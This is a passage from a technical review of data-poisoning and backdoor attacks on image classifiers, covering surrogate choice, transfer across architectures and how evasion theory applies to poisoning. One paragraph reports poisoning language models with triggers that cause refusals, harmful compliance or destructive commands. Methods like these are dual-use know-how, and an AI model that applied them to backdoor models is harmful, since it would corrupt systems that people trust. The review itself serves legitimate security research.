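On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues' poisons reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy under a standard evasion attack from 50.6% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. The cap on the poison perturbations and the victim's adversarial training radius were both 8/255. Four older availability attacks reduced accuracy under evasion by less than 2.5 points. Increasing the victim's radius to 14/255 restored its accuracy under evasion to 52.9%, with 80.0% accuracy on clean images.

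The rise in clean accuracy makes sense if the poison strengthened features that real images contain. It is hard to explain with a shortcut that is absent from clean images. The transfer results also fit the non-robust feature view. Poisons made with a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy under evasion attacks by 12 to 14 points on five other architectures, including DenseNet-121, about as much as on ResNet-18.

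In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023), Wen, Zhao and colleagues lowered accuracy on clean images by making the features of different classes overlap. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the attack. One pushes each image's features away from the average for its class, and the other pulls them towards the average for the nearest other class. With both the poison's perturbation cap and the adversarial training radius set to 8/255, the attack lowered an adversarially trained victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points, the same drop as discarding 83% of the training data. It also worked on victims whose architectures differed from the surrogate's.

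This doesn't contradict the 2021 bound. The victim's clean loss still can't exceed its adversarial loss on the poisoned data, but overlapping classes make the adversarial loss hard to reduce. The attack doesn't fit the shortcut view, because overlapping features make the training labels harder to fit, whereas a shortcut makes them easier. Wen and colleagues conclude that non-robust features matter for poisoning ordinary victims and robust features for adversarially trained ones, and they propose a hybrid attack to harm both. The 13-point drop is still small compared with the drops that availability attacks cause in ordinary victims.

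### Robust surrogates in evasion attacks

Attackers can also adversarially train the surrogate. For evasion attacks, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training* that transfer improved as the surrogate's training radius rose from zero, then worsened as it rose further. They attribute this to a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but makes its input gradients less like those of an ordinarily trained victim. This qualifies Demontis and colleagues' finding that more strongly regularized surrogates are better on average.

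In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa extended the comparison to more architectures in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers with a radius of 2/255, then tested four small surrogates against eight larger victims. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on ImageNet pictures attacked with changes of up to 16/255, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

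| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates had an advantage within and across the two architecture families, with a small deviation when both models were transformers. The advantage was much larger against robust victims, but those victims' low accuracy is only partly due to the attack, since most of them score about 59% to 69% without one. Awad and colleagues think robust models share features people can recognize. In their example, an adversarially trained network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and background. They used only one training radius, so their results don't show where the benefit ends.

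### Robust surrogates in poisoning attacks

The evidence from poisoning is less encouraging for the attacker. Fu and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-18 victims on poisons from surrogates with different radii. The table gives the victims' accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate's training radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
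| 0 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1/255 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 4/255 | 27.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 |

A slightly robust surrogate strengthened the attack by two points on CIFAR-10 and weakened it on the other datasets. The surrogate and victim had the same architecture, though, and the ordinary surrogate's poisons were already so strong that there was little room for improvement.

Robust surrogates clearly helped against adversarially trained victims, and the best surrogate radius was usually close to the victim's. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate with the victim's radius did the most damage when that radius was 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. This resembles the earlier finding for SVMs that surrogates work best when their regularization matches the victim's.

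The rule depends on the attacker's aim. Tao and colleagues wanted to make victims trained with a radius of 8/255 less resistant to evasion, and a surrogate trained with a radius of 2/255 worked best. Such a surrogate still relies on fairly fragile features, which the poison can strengthen. They add that Fowl and colleagues had tried adversarially trained surrogates without producing an effective attack, and attribute this mainly to perturbations that raise the surrogate's loss instead of lowering it.

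None of these papers tests whether poisons made with a slightly robust surrogate transfer to ordinary victims with a different architecture, which would be the closest equivalent of the evasion result. Fu and colleagues changed the architecture only for adversarially trained victims, and Awad and colleagues did not study poisoning. None of the papers compares ordinary and robust surrogates for targeted attacks such as gradient matching.

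## What backdoor triggers show about transfer to unseen models

A backdoor attack poisons the training data and then adds a trigger to test inputs. The second step resembles an evasion attack, but the trigger normally works only if the victim has learned to respond to it. A backdoor designed on a surrogate can therefore fail on an unseen victim either because the victim learns nothing about the trigger from the poisons or because its response to the trigger is too weak to outweigh the rest of the image.

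Three clean-label backdoor attacks each rely on a different similarity between the surrogate and victim models. Hidden-trigger poisons need similar features, Sleeper Agent needs similar training gradients, and Narcissus needs both models to associate similar patterns with a class.

### Hidden triggers and shared features

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extended feature collision to triggers. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify dogs as cats whenever a small coloured patch appears in the picture. The attacker alters a photograph $t$ of a cat until its features match those of a patched dog $\tilde s$. With $h$ for the features, the poison is

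$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \lVert h(x)-h(\tilde s)\rVert^2,\qquad\text{with each colour value within } 16/255 \text{ of } t.$$

The patch never appears in the training data. A victim with the same features as the surrogate learns to label the features of patched dogs "cat", so it later mislabels patched dogs as cats. To make the attack work on new dogs and with the patch in any position, the attacker keeps sampling different dogs and positions while designing the poisons. This averages over the images that may carry the trigger, but not over different networks.

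In one of Saha and colleagues' experiments, a patch covering less than 2% of the image lowered a two-class classifier's accuracy from 98% to 40%. The classifier had been fine-tuned from the same network whose features the attacker had used. The attack mostly fails without that shared network. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, it almost never succeeded when the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on victims trained from scratch, and 3.5% to 5.0% of patched images received the attacker's label. Like ordinary feature collision, the attack supports the shared-extractor view only for victims that keep most of the extractor.

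### Sleeper Agent and training gradients

Souri and colleagues also hide the trigger, but they use gradient matching. The poisons imitate the average parameter gradient of $K$ patched images with the false label:

$$a(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(\tilde s_k),\,y_{\mathrm{false}}\big).$$

Ordinary gradient matching computes gradients on a surrogate trained on clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data and may respond to the poisons differently. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate several times while designing the poisons, each time with the current poisons in its training data. They also select images with large training gradients to poison, because these images have more influence on the weights.

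On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a cap of 16/255, these two additions raised the attack's success rate on newly trained ResNet-18s from 34% to 85%. Retraining alone raised it to 59%. Some of that gain could come from averaging over several sets of weights, since each retraining produces a new set. When every version used the large-gradient images, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with four separate surrogates and no retraining, and 85% of the time with one surrogate retrained four times. The standard errors are four to six percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that adapting to the poisoned data matters more than averaging.

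Two other results support the steering account. Souri and colleagues measured the cosine between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient throughout a victim's training, and it was much higher for the 85% version than for the 34% version. They also poisoned images from all ten classes, keeping each image's correct label, and the victim still gave 42% of patched images the attacker's label. A feature collision could not easily do this, because a poisoned truck labelled "truck" would teach the victim to associate the trigger's features with trucks. The truck's gradient can still push the weights in a direction that helps the attacker.

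Adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 was only a partial defence, reducing the attack's success rate from 85% to 53%. The poison's perturbations could be four times as large as that radius, so the result is weak evidence about whether they contain non-robust features.

### Sleeper Agent on unfamiliar architectures

The alignment measurements used victims with the same architecture as the surrogate. The attack was considerably weaker when the victim's architecture differed. The table gives Souri and colleagues' success rates in percent, again with 1% poison and a cap of 16/255.

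| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with the victim's architecture, retrained | 85.3 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| One ResNet-18, retrained | 85.3 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34 ensemble, not retrained | 70.3 | Not tested | 46.5 |
| Ensemble of the other two architectures, not retrained | 63.1 | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Ensemble including the victim's architecture, not retrained | 68.5 | 67.3 | 85.4 |

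In the fourth row, attacks using a mixture of ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 surrogates succeeded 55% of the time on VGG11, compared with 32% for a single ResNet-18. Variety can thus help against an architecture outside the ensemble, as the averaging view predicts. The gradient-matching benchmark lacked this test, and VGG11 became easier to poison there only when it joined the ensemble. Including the victim's architecture still added 25 to 30 points on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, but only about 5 on ResNet-18.

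Transfer was also asymmetric. Poisons made with a VGG11 surrogate succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 32% in the other direction. VGG11 was also the better surrogate in Chen and colleagues' car experiments.

He and colleagues found a similar drop between architectures. Sleeper Agent poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 91.8% of the time on ResNet-18, 30.2% on MobileNet-V2, 31.9% on VGG11 and 24.7% on a pretrained vision transformer. But another of their tables gives 85.8% for VGG11 with the same cap and share of poison. Both figures are hard to explain if they made all their poisons on ResNet-18, as they write. The lower figure almost equals what Souri and colleagues got with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and the higher one is nearer to what Souri and colleagues got with a VGG11 surrogate. He and colleagues probably matched the surrogate to the victim in one table but not in the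 other.

Adding a sharpness-aware step raised success by 5 to 7 points on the three convolutional networks but by less than 2 on the transformer, so most of the gap between architectures remained.

In the same paper, targeted poisons made by gradient matching lost much less of their success on MobileNet-V2. Retraining may partly explain the difference, because it adapts Sleeper Agent's poisons to how a ResNet-18 in particular responds to them. Neither paper tests this by making poisons on a single surrogate without retraining and then moving them to another architecture. The two success rates also measure different things, since a targeted attack has to change the label of one image and a backdoor has to work on a whole class.

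### Narcissus and patterns typical of a class

Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues choose an arbitrary patch and then look for poisons that will teach it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead design the trigger itself. If the attacker's class is "bird", they look for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes a surrogate $f$ more confident that pictures of birds are birds:

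$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{birds}}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,\text{bird}\big).$$

The attacker adds the pattern to a few bird pictures in the training data, and later adds a stronger version to pictures of other things. The attacker computes the pattern much as in error minimization with one shared pattern per class, but keeps the surrogate's weights fixed. Because most training pictures of birds remain clean, the victim can learn to recognize birds without using the pattern as a shortcut.

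The attacker needs pictures of birds but not the rest of the victim's training data. Zeng and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using a surrogate trained on TinyImageNet, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and then briefly on birds. They poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images with changes of up to 16/255 and tripled the trigger's strength at test time. Across nine pairings of ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0 as surrogate and victim, the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. For every victim, a GoogLeNet surrogate worked at least as well as one with the victim's own architecture.

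Even without the extra training on birds, a ResNet-18 surrogate produced a trigger that succeeded 86% of the time. In a face-recognition test with a surrogate first trained on photographs of other people, three poisoned photographs were enough for a 99.9% success rate.

One possible reason for this broad transfer is that the victim trains on the actual trigger. With hidden triggers, the patch never appears in the training data, so the poisons are connected to it only through the network's features or gradients. But training on the trigger isn't enough. When Zeng and colleagues put arbitrary triggers on 25 correctly labelled bird pictures, the attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time with a patch and 1.4% with a pattern blended into the whole image. Success exceeded 90% only when about 70% of the bird pictures carried the trigger.

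Zeng and colleagues conclude that their pattern points towards the inside of the class. If so, it depends mainly on what pictures of birds have in common and less on a particular network's boundaries between birds and other classes. This explanation is close to the non-robust feature view, although Zeng and colleagues call the features robust, because a defence meant to erase the trigger also began to erase recognizable features of the classes. The pattern is still non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because a small change to an image can add or remove it.

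### Triggers that already fool clean models

If a trigger makes a clean model classify an image as "bird", the attacker has carried out an evasion attack and didn't need the poison. An experiment can control for this by adding the same trigger, at the same strength, to inputs for a victim trained on clean data. The trigger's success on that model is evasion transfer, and only the increase after poisoning is poisoning transfer. For example, if a trigger works on 60% of images with a clean model and 95% with a poisoned one, poisoning contributed 35 percentage points.

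Sleeper Agent passes this test. Souri and colleagues report that the trigger had almost no success on a clean model, and that randomly generated patches worked about as well as their usual trigger after poisoning. The attack therefore very likely succeeded on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 because the poisoning transferred.

The answer for Narcissus is less clear, because its trigger is designed to look like the attacker's class and can change each colour value by up to 48/255 at test time. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model but don't say which trigger they applied, or whether they applied one. A model with 95.6% accuracy misclassifies 4.4% of images, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, ordinary mistakes alone would put about 0.5% of images in any one of them. So the trigger either had no effect on the clean model or wasn't applied.

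A success rate of zero on clean models wouldn't rule out that evasion contributes to the attack. Suppose a clean network scores a picture 5 points higher for "dog" than for "bird", and the trigger raises the "bird" score by 1. Tripling the trigger's strength raises it by 3, so the network still classifies the picture as "dog". If training on the poisons increases the trigger's effect at its original strength from 1 point to 2, the tripled trigger adds 6 points and the attack succeeds. An arbitrary trigger that starts with no effect and gains the same 1 point from training adds only 3 points when tripled, so the attack fails.

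Neither trigger succeeds on the clean network, but the attack works only with the one the network already responded to. A better control would measure both how often the trigger changes a clean model's answer and how much it changes the model's scores. If clean models of all three architectures respond to the Narcissus trigger, part of its transfer has the same cause as evasion transfer, and the poison amplifies it.

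### Poison sets selected on one language model

In language models, an attacker can also choose which examples to poison without optimizing the changes to each one. In *Pick Your Poison* (September 2026), Muhamed, Diab and colleagues selected small sets of poisoned examples that worked especially well on LLaMA-3-8B, then fine-tuned nine other models on the same sets. For each model, they compared the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random ones, judging each set by the model's loss on the attacker's intended response. The selected sets did better on six of the nine models when the trigger was meant to cause refusals, on six when it was meant to cause compliance with harmful requests, and on four when it was meant to produce a destructive computer command. That is 16 wins in 27 comparisons, where chance would give 13 or 14, and many of the margins were small. Because the poisoned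 examples openly pair the trigger with the response, a random set can also implant the backdoor, so these results concern whether the best choice of examples carries over between models. Careful selection made a large difference on LLaMA-3-8B itself, so much of the advantage seems to depend on the model and the attacker's goal.

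## Which explanations from evasion attacks fail for poisoning

Demontis and colleagues extend their evasion theory to poisoning in a single paragraph, keeping the same measures of gradient size, alignment and variance. But the evasion theory makes four assumptions that can fail in poisoning: the victim is fixed, the attack's effect can be approximated as linear, the model classifies the altered input itself, and each model has one set of trained weights.

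### The victim adjusts to the poison

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the convex polytope attack, argue that poisons are harder to transfer because the victim learns from them. In an evasion attack, the attacker may not know the victim's decision boundary, but it is fixed, and the attacker only needs to find a short path across it. In a poisoning attack, the boundary doesn't exist yet, and the poison will help shape it. Zhu and colleagues call such a boundary "more unpredictable" than a fixed one.

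Their experiments give this argument some support. When victims had frozen feature extractors and shared no pretraining images with the surrogates, the poisons transferred better to large networks such as DenseNet-121 than to smaller ones such as SENet-18. When victims trained every layer, SENet-18 was easier to poison than the larger networks. The two tests also differed in how much pretraining data the models shared, so the reversal may not be due entirely to which layers were trained. But a theory that treats the victim as fixed wouldn't predict a reversal.

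Training can also make the victim more predictable. Yu and colleagues ruined models of several architectures with patterns generated from random numbers, and Souri and colleagues' trigger had almost no effect until a model had trained on the poisons. In both cases, the attack worked because the victim adjusted to the poisons. Zhu and colleagues' argument therefore applies best to clean-label targeted attacks, because the victim can fit its training data by learning to tell the poisons from the target. It applies poorly to shortcuts, because relying on the shortcut is the easiest way to fit the data.

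Treating the victim as fixed is still a reasonable approximation when the victim freezes its feature extractor, because training then changes only the final classifier and the early layers can't undo a feature collision.

### Even linear classifiers respond non-linearly to poison

In evasion, the score of a linear classifier changes in exact proportion to the change in the input. Demontis and colleagues note that the straight-line approximation may therefore hold even for large changes if the classifier is linear or strongly regularized. This reasoning doesn't apply to poisoning, because the trained weights of a linear classifier are not a linear function of its training data.

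The earlier ridge model shows the difference. It has ten clean points with input 1 and label 1, and one poisoned point with input $x$ and label −1. Without regularization, training gives the weight $w=(10-x)/(10+x^2)$. The table compares this weight with a straight-line prediction made from $x=1$.

| Position of the poison | Predicted weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
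| 10 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 20 | −3.74 | −0.02 |

The prediction is useful only when the poison moves a short distance. Beyond about 20.5, moving it further weakens the attack, because the model can fit a very distant poison with a tiny negative weight.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the outcome of training a neural network may not vary smoothly with the data. However, the linear explanation still holds for small changes to regularized classifiers, where Demontis and colleagues found that better-aligned surrogates produced more damaging poisons.

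### The evasion bound and its training-time counterpart

The lower bound on the probability of transfer in *TRS* goes beyond the straight-line approximation. Transfer here means that the surrogate and the victim both classify the original input correctly and both give the altered one the attacker's label. Suppose the attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$, and the two models misclassify clean inputs with probabilities $\hat\eta$ and $\eta$. Then

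$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\hat\eta+\eta)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+\hat c\,(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon+c}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon+c}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine between the models' input gradients over the input space. The constants $\hat c$ and $c$ compare how far the attack must lower each model's loss with the size of that model's gradient. Both include the earlier allowance of $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ for curvature, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the guarantee.

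The bound simplifies to $1-\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$ if the attack always works on the surrogate, neither model makes ordinary errors, $\hat c=-\varepsilon$, and $c=0$. A lowest cosine of 0.96 between the two models' gradients then guarantees transfer at least 72% of the time, and 0.8 guarantees 37%. Even under these favorable conditions, the bound guarantees nothing if the lowest cosine is 0.5 or below, meaning the gradients are somewhere at least 60 degrees apart. *TRS* also proves an upper bound showing that smooth models with dissimilar gradients resist transfer.

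We can look for a training-time version by replacing the input with the whole set of poisons, and each model's loss with the attacker's loss after that model has trained on the poisons. The table shows what happens to the main terms.

| Term | Meaning in evasion | Counterpart in poisoning | Can the attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Failure rate on the surrogate | Failure rate on retrained surrogates | Yes, by retraining |
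| $\hat\eta,\eta$ | Error rates on clean inputs | Error rates of models trained without poison | Only for the surrogate |
| $\varepsilon$ | Size of the change to one input | Combined size of the changes to all poisons | Yes, but it is much larger |
| $R_{\min}$ | Lowest cosine between input gradients | Lowest cosine between poisoning gradients | No, because it requires the victim |
| $\beta$ | Maximum rate of change of the input gradient | Maximum rate of change of the poisoning gradient | Doubtful, because it may be infinite |

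Suppose the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The change to one CIFAR-10 image then has a length of at most 1.7, but the combined change to 500 images can have a length of 39. The curvature allowance grows with the square of this length, so for the same $\beta$ it is 500 times as large. $\beta$ is also likely to change, because it must now account for the effect of retraining. In the ridge example, the model's score is linear in its input, so its input gradient is constant, but the score still depends nonlinearly on the poison.

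The bound might keep the same form for regularized logistic regression when the changes are small and affect only a few poisons. For ordinary neural network training, the smoothness condition is the main obstacle.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* weakens that condition for evasion by measuring curvature near real data instead of taking the worst case over all inputs. It generally assumes a victim trained on ordinary data, and finds that surrogates trained on augmented data have gradients less similar to such a victim's. This held for Mix-Up, blanking out parts of images, pasting parts of one image into another, and softening the labels. The paper proposes that this happens because a shift in the training data changes a model's gradients.

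A poisoned victim has trained on shifted data, so alignment measured between two clean models may overstate their alignment once one of them trains on poison. This may partly explain why retraining the surrogate on the current poisons made the Sleeper Agent attack more effective.

### Clean data limit which weights the attacker can reach

An evasion attacker alters the image that the model will classify, so other images don't affect the result. A poison affects other images only by changing the model's weights, and training on clean data counteracts that change. The outcome therefore depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, which has no equivalent in the evasion theory.

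Lu and colleagues extend their threshold for logistic regression to more than two classes. If $w$ is the set of weights the attacker wants training to reach, $g$ is the average parameter gradient of the clean data there, and $K$ is the number of classes, the minimum number of poisons per clean example is

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{w^{\top}g}{W\big((K-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}.$$

$W$ is Lambert's function, where $W(z)$ is the number $u$ that solves $ue^u=z$. The denominator is 0.28 for two classes, as before, and about 1.10 for ten. For two-class linear classifiers with no limits on the poisons, the attacker can reach $w$ above this threshold but not below it. For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the attacker can reach $w$.

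The threshold concerns particular weights, and an attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching them. In one test, Lu and colleagues chose weights that would lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7 percentage points. The two-class formula, which they found more informative in practice, gave a threshold of 1.29 poisons per clean image, and the proven ten-class threshold is about a quarter of that. Yet with only 0.03 poisons per clean image, the attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, almost two-thirds of the drop the chosen weights would have caused. With 1.29, it lowered accuracy by 20 points.

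Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their replies to reviewers, *ICML 2023 rebuttal* (2023), that an attack below the threshold may still cause a similar drop in accuracy. They add that scaling the chosen weights down reduces the threshold. Suppose the attacker wants a two-class logistic regression to misclassify every clean point, and picks weights for which $w^{\top}x=-2$ for each clean point, where $x$ is the point multiplied by its label. By the formula, the attacker needs 6.3 poisons per clean point. Dividing the weights by 20 reduces this to 0.19, and every prediction is still wrong.

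### One dataset can produce many victims

The evasion formula compares one surrogate with one victim. But for poisoning, Demontis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training may not have a unique solution.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) show that this matters even when the attacker knows everything about the victim except how a particular training run will turn out. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with StingRay, a clean-label targeted attack that makes poisons resemble the target in one of the network's inner layers. Of 100 attacks, 78 worked on the attacker's copy, but only 70 of those also worked on the victim. Another four worked on the victim after failing on the copy. Suciu and colleagues trace the difference to their software, which didn't always process the training images in the same order.

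In the same paper, an evasion attack with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time on both the attacker's copy and the victim, because they were the same fixed model. StingRay also succeeded equally often on the copy and the victim, at 50%, when the victim was a linear SVM for detecting Android malware. Unlike training a neural network, training a linear SVM doesn't depend on random starting weights.

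The one-solution assumption is therefore reasonable for some simple classifiers and for linear classifiers on frozen features. For other victims, the attacker has to consider a range of training outcomes, which is where the averaging view starts. But poisons can still transfer when training has multiple possible outcomes. Without augmentation, Geiping and colleagues' poisons worked on every newly trained ResNet-18 they tested.

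### What the attacker doesn't know

Suciu and colleagues also measured how attacks weaken when the attacker has less knowledge or control. Their framework, FAIL, covers the features the attacker can see, the learning algorithm, the training examples (called instances) and leverage (the features the attacker can change). They applied it to an evasion attack on handwritten digits and to StingRay on CIFAR-10 photographs and Android apps. The figures are the percentage of all attempted attacks that succeeded on the victim. Ranges cover several versions of the same limit on the attacker.

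| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 74 | 50 |
| Some of the input features | 3–7 | 67–74 | 5–13 |
| The exact architecture or learning algorithm | 10–20 | 68–72 | 42–48 |
| Some or all of the victim's training data | 18–19 | 68–76 | 24–39 |
| Control over some features | 4–80 | 72–79 | 13–32 |

Evasion success fell sharply under most of these limits, while the success of poisoning on photographs hardly changed. This difference doesn't show that poisons generally transfer better, because the attacks used different datasets and two choices in the photograph experiment favoured the attacker. The attacker always aimed for the class that the surrogate ranked second for the target, and the victim updated a trained network instead of starting from random weights. In the Android experiment, where victims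 trained from scratch, hiding features protected them about as well against poisoning as against evasion.

On images, evasion and poisoning differed most clearly when the attacker could change only some of the pixels. Evasion success fell to 4% when the attacker could change only 18% of the image, but poisoning succeeded 72% of the time when the attacker could change 25% of each image. An evasion attacker has to push one image across the decision boundary using only the permitted pixels, while the poisoner could spread the changes over about 19 images. The Android attacks were less successful when the attacker could change only some features, although the lowest figures in the last row also reflect limited knowledge of the training data.

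Suciu and colleagues suggest another difference specific to training. A poison may work better if its unaltered original is also in the victim's training data, because the two reinforce each other. Their evidence is a drop from 69% to 62% between two versions of the photograph attack, but with 100 attacks each, this could easily be chance.

### Some targets are much easier than others

Most of the explanations so far concern the match between surrogate and victim, but Xu and colleagues asked whether properties of the target image predict success. They trained 100 clean ResNet-18s for 40 epochs each. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they measured the share of the 4,000 total epochs in which the network classified it correctly, which they call "ergodic prediction accuracy" (EPA). They hypothesized that images with a high EPA would be harder to poison.

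They then ran gradient matching on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, trying each of the nine wrong labels. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-EPA images and 94% on low-EPA ones. Clean networks already misclassify many low-EPA images, which may explain part of this gap.

A more careful test by Xu and colleagues avoids that problem. They selected airplane images that clean networks classified with high confidence at the end of training, then tried to make poisoned networks classify them as birds. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on images with an EPA near 1 and 91% of the time on images with an average EPA of 0.92. Only the finished model matters for an evasion attack, but here the finished clean networks had an average confidence above 99.8% in the correct class for both groups, and the groups differed only in their training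 history.

In a small test with ten targets per group, the attack succeeded about as often on hard targets as on easy ones, but with fifty times as much poison. It succeeded 70% of the time on easy targets with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and 73% of the time on hard targets with 5% poisoned.

EPA is much less useful for ordinary targets. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for the centred polytope attack. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching in one test succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA targets and 25% of the time on low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that TinyImageNet had too few images per class for the networks to learn the classes well, which made the networks' training histories noisy.

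The choice of false label also matters, but EPA doesn't account for it, so Xu and colleagues tested two measures that do. One is the smallest single training step that would make a clean model give the target the false label. The other applies the threshold of Lu and colleagues to the weights that result from such a step. Both generally identified the easier labels. The average thresholds ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% of poison used in the attacks. Unreachable weights are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, though exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee success.

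These experiments don't show whether the target matters more than the match between models, because the attacker always knew the victim's architecture and training scheme. The gap between easy and hard airplanes was 47 percentage points. In Geiping and colleagues' benchmark test, moving from a ResNet-18 victim to VGG11 lowered gradient matching's success rate by 37 points. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different set-ups and the first compares extreme targets. The effects may also interact, since a poorly matched surrogate might still be good enough for an easy target.

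### Which evasion claims carry over

| Claim from evasion attacks | Carries over? | Evidence from poisoning | Experiment that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage is proportional to gradient alignment | Partly | Alignment tracks damage in simple classifiers, but large changes break the formula | Train networks smoothly enough to compute poisoning gradients, then compare alignment with the loss after retraining |
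| Smooth models with well-aligned gradients guarantee transfer | Not in its present form | Retraining may not respond smoothly to poison | Measure how fast the poisoning gradient changes, first in logistic regression and then in small networks |
| Simple surrogates are best | Partly | Matching the victim's regularization often works better | Vary regularization in deep surrogates and victims with equal clean accuracy |
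| Slightly robust surrogates transfer better to ordinary victims | Not so far | Small, mixed effects on victims with the surrogate's architecture | Test the same poisons on other architectures |
| Varied surrogates help against unfamiliar architectures | Carried over | A mixed ensemble improved Sleeper Agent's success on VGG11 | Not needed for the basic claim |
| Models trained on similar data share non-robust features | Partly | This explains some availability attacks on victims that learn from labels | Test whether adversarial training with a very small radius stops targeted poisons |
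| Hiding input features protects the victim | Partly | It protected the Android classifier but not the photograph classifier | Run evasion and poisoning attacks on the same data and victims |
| The finished model's confidence identifies easy targets | Not for airplanes | Training history separated targets that had similar final confidence | Repeat the test with other classes and datasets |
| The match between surrogate and victim largely determines success | Partly | Success also varies widely between targets when the attacker knows the architecture | Attack the same easy and hard targets with matched and mismatched surrogates |
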